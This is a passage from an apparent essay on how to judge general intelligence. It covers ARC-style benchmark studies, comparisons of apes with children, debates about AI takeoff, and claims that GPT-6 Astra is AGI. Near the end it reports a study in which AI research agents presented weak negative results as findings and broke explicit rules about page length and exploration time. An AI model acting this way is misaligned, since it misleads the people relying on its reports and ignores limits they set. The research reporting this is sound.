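| List the moves | Researchers | Model | Researchers |
| List the moves, method supplied | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Write a program | Critics | Model | Critics |

A short program is a far better representation of the solution than a list of 32,767 moves, but the critics, rather than the models, chose it. The models supplied the method, though they could probably recall it because it appears in many programming textbooks. The trials therefore weaken the original conclusion by showing that the models could use a good representation, but they don't show that the models would have chosen it. To test that, researchers could accept any answer that a checker can turn into a valid solution and count how many models write a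 program without being asked.

### Right answers from unintended rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a test that comes closer to measuring a model's own choice of representation. Its puzzles are in the style of ARC and are grouped by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Several rules may fit a puzzle's example grids, so the solver has to choose how to describe the change.

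People did far better than machines in 2023, but two years later the scores were close. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the test grids and people solved 73%. They also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether the rule used the intended concept.

In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 described it that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the middle colour, a similar rule from Claude happened to give the right answer.

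When o3 could also run Python code, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. But the researchers couldn't classify the rules for about another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, people would have been about level with o3, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 27% to 7%.

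Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw coloured pictures, while the models got grids of digits. People therefore had no code numbers to sort by, and nobody has tested whether they would use such shortcuts if they had the digits. When the models got pictures instead, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% with Python. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids, so it often found the right rule for a picture but couldn't apply it. A score for correct grids alone would not show this.

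### Newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A solver with a good description of a rule should be able to use it in several ways. The models therefore had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

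Part of the drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as in CL-bench. More tellingly, models sometimes failed to apply rules they had correctly written as programs. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but got one of the other tests wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time.

However, the models took each test in a separate conversation, so they had to work out the rule each time, whereas a person who had found it would normally keep it for the next question. The models also mostly ran with low reasoning effort, and there was no formal comparison with people. The results show that these models didn't reliably find the same description twice, which is different from finding it and being unable to use it.

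A good description should also work on every case. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tried, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures may be slips, but others probably come from rules that fit only some of the grids. When the researchers gave a small network 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, the share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 2% to 58%, so three examples had apparently left it with partial rules.

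Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal states across puzzles. They took one puzzle, a second that required the same operation (such as recolouring or moving an object) and a third that required a different one. Qwen's internal state for the first puzzle was closer to its state for the second than for the third up to 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The small network, which had learned only from these puzzles, reached 86%. Neither model's developers had supplied this grouping, which is evidence against Roitblat's claim that people provide all the representations. But the researchers haven't shown that the models use the grouping to solve the puzzles.

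Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, and low scores for Qwen say little about it.

### How to measure the capacity alone

An experimenter could give the same problem in a good form and a bad form, and estimate how many solvers move from the bad one to the good one unprompted. Let g be the success rate with the good form and b the rate with the bad form. Let u be the success rate of those who stay with the bad form. If those who switch do as well as those who started with the good form, the share who switch is

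s = (b − u) / (g − u).

For example, suppose 90% of people solve the domino puzzle when the squares are labelled "bread" and "butter", 36% solve it on a blank board, and nobody solves it without thinking of two kinds of square. Then 36/90, or 40%, of those given the blank board thought of the two kinds themselves. If 10% of the people who don't think of them solve the puzzle some other way, the share falls to about 33%.

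This measure can reverse the ranking from an ordinary test. Suppose solver X gets 95% of problems right in good form and 19% in bad form, solver Y gets 60% and 48%, and u is zero for both. On a test with equal numbers of each form, X scores 57% and Y 54%, because X is better at using a good description. But Y is much better at finding one, since it switched in 80% of the bad-form cases and X in only 20%.

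The same person can't fairly take both forms of a puzzle, because the good form gives the idea away, so the experimenter needs two matched groups. A language model can take each form in a separate conversation. Famous puzzles are useless for models and risky for people, since either may remember the answer. With a new puzzle, the experimenter still needs to check that solvers really switched representations, for example by making the problem bigger. Someone who counts colours needs little more time for a board with 10,000 squares, while someone who tries arrangements will never finish. This check would also detect a good representation that the experimenter hadn't thought of.

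Beger and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles twice, once with the usual digits for colours and once with symbols such as ! and @ instead. Nothing else changed, and the model could have swapped the symbols for digits before it started. Its average score over two runs was 79% with digits and 65% with symbols. The researchers see this as a sign that the model had become too used to digits in training, though symbols may also be harder for a model to process.

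The fall shows that GPT-5.2 didn't always switch from symbols to digits, or didn't benefit when it did. We can't tell from the fall how often the model switched, because it can also solve many of the puzzles in symbols, and nobody measured how many. The researchers could count the switches by searching the model's reasoning for translations into digits, then tell it to translate first and see whether the score returns to 79%.

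## Comparisons of humans with other apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes, and the human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six million years ago. Yet people have visited the Moon, while the largest tool kit of any wild chimpanzee group has around 20 items. Many writers attribute this difference to general intelligence. Some forecasters argue that if a modest change in brains produced a vast change in achievement, a modest change in an AI system might do the same, perhaps suddenly.

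People who behaved much as we do were living in Africa 70,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and science much later, so a modern brain was not enough for a Moon landing. Foragers with stone tools did spread to more of the world than any other land vertebrate, and a modern brain may have been enough for that. The lesson for AI depends on what changed in human brains and how much of human achievement came from that change.

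### One set of tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who are old enough to talk but have had no schooling. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward while cups changed places, or choosing the cup that rattled. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

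Herrmann and colleagues argued that the children should lead by a similar margin on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture.

| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
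| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (what others see or intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The pattern fits the cultural prediction, but the social and physical averages each depend heavily on one task. The social learning task, which had three trials, accounts for about two-thirds of the children's social lead over chimpanzees. Without it, the lead would fall from 38 points to 20. The tie in the physical average depends on a single trial in which the subject had to fetch a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Without that trial, the children would lead by about 5 points, because they did better on the three other causality tasks. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality could therefore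 be understanding hidden causes, including the thoughts behind other people's actions.

Guessing also narrows the gap in scores on the physical tasks. It could produce a correct answer in 90% of those tasks but only 33% of the social ones, and it helps weak performers most.

The tie is also hard to interpret because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children. It would show that children learn about the physical world much faster if the chimpanzees had needed most of those years to reach 68%, but not if chimpanzees reach that level by the age of three. A single round of tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

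Some critics suspect that the apes did badly on social tasks because the tester was human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier versions of these tasks gave similar results when another ape took the human's place. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects. Domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, so social skill can evolve without a general improvement. But dogs are a special case because people bred them to live with humans.

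A more serious doubt concerns what the tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much larger brains. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use, and on none of the social tasks. Either brain size matters little for these skills, or the tests miss much of what larger brains do. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the designers chose tasks to detect skills specific to humans, so the tests may understate differences among other species. The tests might also miss a general advantage that humans have over apes.

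### General factors in animals

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews research on whether animals that do well on one test also do well on others. In mice, a general factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in scores, close to the human figure, and is related to attention and working memory. In one group of rhesus macaques, it explained 48%.

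The evidence for a general factor of intelligence in great apes is mixed. In 2010, Herrmann's group reanalysed its data and found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. Since a general factor regularly appears in humans on other tests, its absence in the children may be due more to these tests than to the children's minds. In 2014, Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a shortened version of the tests and did find a general factor. They estimated that about half of the variation in it was heritable, and the results were similar when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

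*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for a year and a half. The apes took six tests over ten sessions, and the researchers also included the same apes' results from other tasks. Scores on nonsocial tasks, such as reasoning about quantities, correlated positively and substantially with one another. Scores on social tasks correlated neither with one another nor with the nonsocial scores. For example, an ape that was good at following a person's gaze was no more likely than others to understand a person's gestures.

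This counts against a single ability governing everything an ape does, but it doesn't rule out a broad ability behind the nonsocial tasks. Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* goes much too far in claiming that the result proves ape social cognition follows completely different evolutionary lines from ours. With 48 animals, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.28. Bohn says researchers have no tests built specifically for ape cognition, so the social tasks may not measure social ability very well.

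Even a perfect study of this kind would not explain why humans outperform other apes. Like the factor studies of people, it can detect only abilities on which the tested individuals differ, and humans may do better because of something that nearly all humans have and no other ape does. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make a related objection to Burkart and colleagues, that we can learn little about how minds evolved from a general factor in a set of scores.

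### Three explanations

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) proposes that humans can store more information than other apes and pass more of it per second between systems such as memory and attention. It attributes this to humans having more neurons, packed more densely, in the cortex. It rejects what it calls "silver bullet" theories, which credit one special adaptation such as grammar or social reasoning, because no single adaptation would explain human success in all the other areas.

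A small increase in capacity can produce what looks like a new ability. If a problem requires keeping four things in mind at once, an animal that can manage only three will fail every time, while one that can manage four may succeed every time. One such problem is recognising that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, which requires relating two pairs. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution.

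Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, emphasise learning from others. They accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but think this difference is far too small to explain human success. Their main example is survival in the Arctic. The Inuit of King William Island, in northern Canada, needed layered caribou-skin clothing, snow houses with tunnels that kept in the heat, lamps that burned seal fat and a method of ambushing seals at their breathing holes. No individual could invent all this in a lifetime. Each generation learned most of it from others and sometimes added a small improvement.

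In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice off the same island. It was well equipped and had brought food for three years, but every member died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the local Inuit how to make clothes and hunt seals, and survived with his crew. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen led only six men, while Franklin had started with more than a hundred, who would have been hard to feed by hunting even with Inuit skills.

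The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors lived for about 40 years without kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools but could not make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island visited in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they adopted them at once. The Polar Inuit had not become less intelligent, so they must have lost the ability because they lost the knowledge.

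This is strong evidence that people need accumulated knowledge, but it comes only from comparing people with other people, so it cannot show why chimpanzees never accumulated such knowledge. Boyd and colleagues say that humans have a uniquely developed ability to learn from others, which leaves open what that ability consists of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, favours a third explanation, that evolution improved a central ability to learn, which made people better at learning almost everything. He reasons that people have no separate instinct for calculus or rocket design, and that six million years is a short time to evolve dozens of complex new abilities. This explanation differs from greater capacity because it concerns how people learn, not only how much information they can handle. The breadth of human skill fits it well, but also fits the cultural explanation, since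 someone who can learn from others can learn any subject that others know.

| Explanation | What humans have more of | Which of the five capacities it names |
|---|---|---|
| Information capacity | Memory, and transfer of information within the brain | Sample-efficiency and ceiling of performance |
| Learning from others | Skills and knowledge from earlier generations | Verbal learning, along with imitation, which is not one of the five |
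| Central learning ability | A method of learning that works in many domains | Sample-efficiency over great task breadth, and perhaps choice of representation |

These explanations can each be partly true. Burkart and colleagues suggest that copying others still requires individual practice, so selection for social learning could also have improved general learning. A larger information capacity would also help people follow a demonstration. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that social learning is especially demanding because the learner must keep up with someone else. This would explain why the children's largest lead in the 2007 study was in social learning.

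### Observations that would separate them

A practical test is to give apes and young children new problems and vary three things separately: how much the learner must keep in mind, whether anyone demonstrates a solution, and what kind of problem it is. The most direct test, raising a child without any culture, would be monstrous.

If information capacity explains the human lead over other apes, the lead should be small on problems with a light information load and grow as the load increases, with or without a demonstration. If learning from others explains it, the lead should be small without a demonstration and much larger with one. If a central learning ability explains it, children should improve faster than other apes on each new kind of problem, even when the load is light and there is no demonstration. Researchers would have to repeat the tests at several ages, since older children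 use methods that adults have taught them.

Existing evidence covers only parts of this design. The puzzle-box result favours capacity, because the length of the solution mattered even when everyone could watch a demonstration. But Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that researchers rarely compare how fast different species learn alone and from others. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the third stage was too much to remember or too hard to copy.

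In Herrmann and colleagues' study, young children and apes performed similarly on physical tasks, which seems to count against Cantlon and Piantadosi's capacity theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that very young children also have limited capacity, so they should perform like apes on many tasks. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure capacity separately at each age, because any tie could otherwise be explained by the children's low capacity.

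Teaching apes parts of human culture narrows the gap between them and humans but does not close it. Chimpanzees trained to use tokens for "same" and "different" can solve problems about relations between relations that apes usually fail. Kanzi, a bonobo trained to communicate with people, understood many sentences but produced shorter ones than a two-year-old child does. More generally, apes do not reach a child's level even with more direct teaching than a child would get. Some of the gap must therefore come from differences between the learners, not just from access to human culture.

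### From apes to forecasts

Each explanation supports a different forecast. If humans outperform other apes because they have more capacity, a forecaster needs to know how several times more capacity would affect an AI system. The best evidence is AI's own record, because developers have tripled the computing power used in training many times. Some abilities may still appear abruptly as capacity passes a threshold, such as the ability to solve a problem that requires holding four things in mind. If the reason is instead a central learning ability, a better learning method could improve AI performance in many fields at once, and past trends might give little warning.

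Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the human case is poor evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, whatever the mechanism. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for millions of years. When such changes began to help our ancestors reproduce, progress was fast because many simple improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and usefulness should grow fairly steadily.

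Christiano thinks forecasters are wrong to infer from human technology that intelligence itself improved in a jump. He thinks the mistake is similar to one that could be made about lorry engines. If a company chooses engines for power alone for 20 years and then starts choosing them for fuel economy, fuel economy will improve sharply in the first few years, even though the engineers are no better than before. Someone who looked only at fuel economy would mistake this for a breakthrough.

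The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and gave a rough probability that each was the most important. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other mental skills are nearly human (40%), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for a species below that level to acquire (15%). Only the second reason fits Christiano's argument well. If either of the others is right, the path to human-level ability includes a sharp rise even for a designer who aims for culture from the start.

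A simple calculation shows how culture could suddenly become useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, and one failure loses it, the skill lasts on average for

1 / (1 − f)

attempts at copying. That is 10 attempts when f is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Small, steady improvements in copying therefore produce larger and larger gains in how long knowledge survives, and knowledge that lasts longer has more time to accumulate improvements. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland that makes the same point.

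Ngo also doubts that developers will always find the simple improvements. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published a book criticizing them. Developers today specify the training task but don't design the resulting abilities in detail, so they may fail to train an important ability or not know how to train it. Ngo gave a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and a 50% probability that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture.

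One reader of Ngo's post reasoned that Christiano's argument required both claims to be true, multiplied these figures, and gave it only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. He replied that the discussion was several steps removed from the original question, and that each step left more room for error. Another reader objected that Christiano's argument only requires developers to judge systems by usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzee culture, even if developers are no better than evolution at finding improvements.

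This second objection is convincing about overall usefulness but less so about particular abilities, because developers can select only for what they measure. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026. A forecaster who cared mainly about AI systems' ability to learn unfamiliar games would have seen a jump, even if the systems' general usefulness grew smoothly.

### How little anyone knows about the origins of culture

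Some critics reject both sides' use of the human case because nobody knows how human culture began. Many animals pass something on by teaching, imitation or changes to their surroundings, so our ancestors probably weren't the first to pass on information by means other than genes. They may long have been able to learn more from one another than was worth learning, until fire, larger groups or closer cooperation made the extra knowledge useful. In that case, the important change was in the environment, not in the brain.

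The traits of living people are an unreliable guide to what happened first. Many adults in Europe can digest milk, but this ability spread after people began to keep dairy animals, so it can't be why they began. Children's skill at social learning may likewise be partly a result of culture, since people have lived with culture for thousands of generations and those who learned from it quickly would have had an advantage. The 2007 experiment shows what children can do now, but it doesn't show whether culture began because of this skill.

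The criticism is sound, and it weakens reassuring forecasts as much as alarming ones. If we don't know why human achievement took off, we can't say that the cause is absent from AI development. The human case is still weak evidence that some kinds of mind can make large, fast gains, but it gives little indication of when to expect them.

### What models have already inherited

If culture does explain most of the gap between humans and other apes, a language model is unlikely to make a similar gain in ability by suddenly getting access to human knowledge, because it already receives a large part of that knowledge in pretraining. Our ancestors had to build it up over thousands of generations. Later models can still make better use of the same text, but the amount of text grows slowly compared with what models have already read.

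Written text also leaves out much of what people learn from one another. Boyd and colleagues stress that people often follow traditional methods without knowing why they work, which makes them hard to write down in full. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but couldn't build one until someone showed them how. A model may describe a trade well but lack what a trainee learns by watching an expert and having mistakes corrected. Recordings of people at work, or practice with feedback, might then improve the model more than additional text would.

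The cultural explanation also allows for another kind of jump, in which AI systems accumulate their own knowledge. They have a great advantage over people because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, while a human expert needs years to teach a skill. But copying preserves only what is already in the weights, and the models in Liu's experiment were poor at using short notes to pass on what they had discovered while in use. A forecaster who accepts the cultural explanation should therefore track both how well each generation of AI systems performs on its own and whether it can start from what the previous one discovered.

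## Deployed systems and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

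Brockman doesn't seem to have had a precise threshold in mind. BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him saying the new era was starting "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he describes AGI as a blurry idea and recalls that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

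Huang had declared AGI before, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless. His company also sells the chips used to train Astra. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more to come. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but nobody can check the claim because it came without a test.

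The AGI Society tried to supply the missing tests by comparing Astra's public results with criteria researchers had proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test, and for some proposals, including Turing's, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage recently proposed ten very different tasks and count success on eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus says Astra succeeds on one or two.

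ARC Prize, whose games Astra had nearly mastered, was also cautious. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had said, "We do not yet have AGI." In September, ARC Prize said only that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, which is far more than 135 small games can test.

### Astra and the five capacities

Astra can do a wide range of tasks, at least on a computer. Besides Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The differences between these scores are weak evidence of Astra's relative strengths, because the tests differ in difficulty. Comparing Astra with people would require human scores on the same tasks. The most obvious gap is physical work. To pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test,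 for example, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which a language model can't attempt without a robot.

The evidence is strongest for sample-efficiency, since Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has published a similar result for Astra in a setting as open-ended as an ordinary job. The ARC-AGI-3 result also leaves out pretraining, which some researchers would count. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn better, a standard Astra doesn't meet.

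Astra's ceiling of performance is harder to judge because it has solved nearly all of the FrontierMath problems. Solutions to open problems would help to show how high it is, but the AGI Society warns against crediting one system with another's work. Days after the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. This is one expert's impression, but it is consistent with Astra being near the top of human ability in many fields and not clearly beyond it.

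In verbal learning, Astra did almost perfectly with the short notes in Liu's experiment, but the CL-bench studies, which use much longer documents, tested only earlier models. We therefore don't know how reliably Astra follows a long document such as an employer's handbook.

Astra's notes and code provide some direct evidence on choice of representation. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for the notes it kept while playing. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", describes a sequence of moves by the lengths of two coloured mechanisms rather than by the 4,096 cells on the screen. In a different set-up that let Astra run code, it wrote a small library of programs for some games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then checked its predictions against what happened.

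These observations show that Astra can devise useful descriptions, but ARC Prize selected the examples and didn't measure how much the shorthand helped. Researchers could restrict Astra's notes to ordinary sentences and see how far its score falls. They could also give its shorthand to a weaker model. If that model then played much better, finding the description would account for a large part of the difference in performance between the two.

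### The argument that AGI is already here

The best-known academic argument that AGI has arrived predates Astra. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that existing language models have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the same university, they define it as breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

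Chen and colleagues reject requirements for general intelligence that people don't meet either. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task. People have false memories and biases, so a model's invented facts shouldn't disqualify it. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, so the ability to move can't be essential to intelligence. Chen and colleagues also think that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent.

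They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they can cite a Turing test where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that we would not ask more of a person.

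The point about perfection is convincing, since a test that every human fails can't be a test of human-level intelligence. The inference from the second tier is weaker because it relies on correlations between abilities in people, as a university does when it uses exam results. A student with a gold medal in mathematics can probably also learn a clerical job and manage a month-long project, but a tester would have to check a language model for each of these abilities.

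The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a change of term that can mislead readers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He separates generality from level of ability, and thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman at a single task. By his definition, AGI could have existed for years and still be bad at most jobs.

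### What the critics require

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks. A model trained on material close to a benchmark may do well on the test but badly on slightly different work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work.

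They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. In one study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. Measuring only agreement would not capture this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on a model when evidence is scarce.

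Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a small economic effect could come from slow adoption rather than limited ability. They also criticise definitions based on behaviour while appealing to Legg and Hutter's, which is itself based on behaviour. Its formula supports the demand for success in many environments, but it counts only reward, so a system that earned the reward by an alien process would score just as high.

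Parts of this dispute would survive even if both sides agreed on every observation.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models fail when a task differs slightly from the benchmark? | Fact | Error rates of models and people on altered tasks |
| How much do models depend on people during long tasks? | Fact | Records of how often people have to step in |
| Does it matter how a system reaches its answers? | Fact, if the process predicts later failures; otherwise the meaning of the word | Tests in conditions where the processes should give different answers |
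| Must a general intelligence learn lastingly? | Meaning of the word | A choice of definition |
| Must it have goals of its own? | Meaning of the word | A choice of definition |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definition and one position that rejects the question. The definition based on task performance supports the claim, but those based on levels of capability, human mental abilities and efficient learning do not. An economic definition leaves the claim undecided without evidence that AI has replaced labour.

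A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. AI systems still did poorly in the ARC-AGI-2 competition at that time, so Astra's results give the most reason to reconsider the verdict based on efficient learning. They matter little for a definition that requires lasting memory.

### Strange intelligence

Chen and colleagues infer broad ability from excellent results, and many sceptics infer a lack of it from a silly mistake. Both inferences work when applied to people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that neither is safe for AI.

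They call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". A strange intelligence is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even in a subject it has mastered, it may make errors that few people would make. KataGo is an example within a single game, because it fails to see when a ring of stones is threatened.

A mistake on an easy task therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a system lacks broad ability. Nor does an excellent result on one kind of task show that the system can do other kinds. For example, language models score above average on human IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they can handle a wide range of real situations.

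Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale of general intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argue that any way of weighting those goals and environments is partly arbitrary. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, just as changing the reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's measure. But a system that scores higher than another on every task ranks above it under any weighting, so not every ranking is arbitrary.

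Their point about errors needs a similar limit. If mistakes never counted, nobody could show that a system lacked broad ability. One miscounted word is little evidence about a model's other skills, but failing a third of randomly chosen office tasks would be good evidence that it isn't generally competent at office work. Strange errors also make a system harder to supervise. A manager can supervise a trainee less closely after he has handled several hard cases well, because he will probably handle the easy ones too, but she can't assume this with a strange intelligence.

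### Agents with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed agents on work that nobody had adapted to fit a scoring rule. The agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and additional computing power for experiments. It also had full access to the web, but couldn't look up the findings because they weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

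The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to the original authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also spent less than half the money, finished hours early, and broke explicit rules about exploration time and paper length.

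These failures don't correspond neatly to any one of the five capacities. Ignoring a page limit is a failure to follow written instructions, and sticking to a hopeless design is close to a failure to find a better description of the problem. Judging whether work is good enough and deciding how to use the remaining time are further abilities, which a short test hardly requires. The agents could therefore have done well on most benchmarks and still produced bad papers.

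The study has only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Two of the leading authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive, and the paper discusses possible biases. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original software is unlikely to explain them fully.

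A more serious gap is that the study had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a different team given six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection. That team would probably have noticed the page limit, but the study can't show how much better its science would have been. The study also didn't test Astra, so it is mainly evidence against the claims that earlier models were AGI. It counts against the same claim about Astra only if Astra still has those models' weaknesses.

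### Learning on the job

In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others argued that language models can't learn on the job the way a new employee does. After a month, an employee knows, for example, that one supplier invoices in dollars and that the manager dislikes long emails. She also makes better guesses in cases nobody has explained to her. A model with fixed weights starts every conversation in the same state, unless someone gives it a record of earlier ones.

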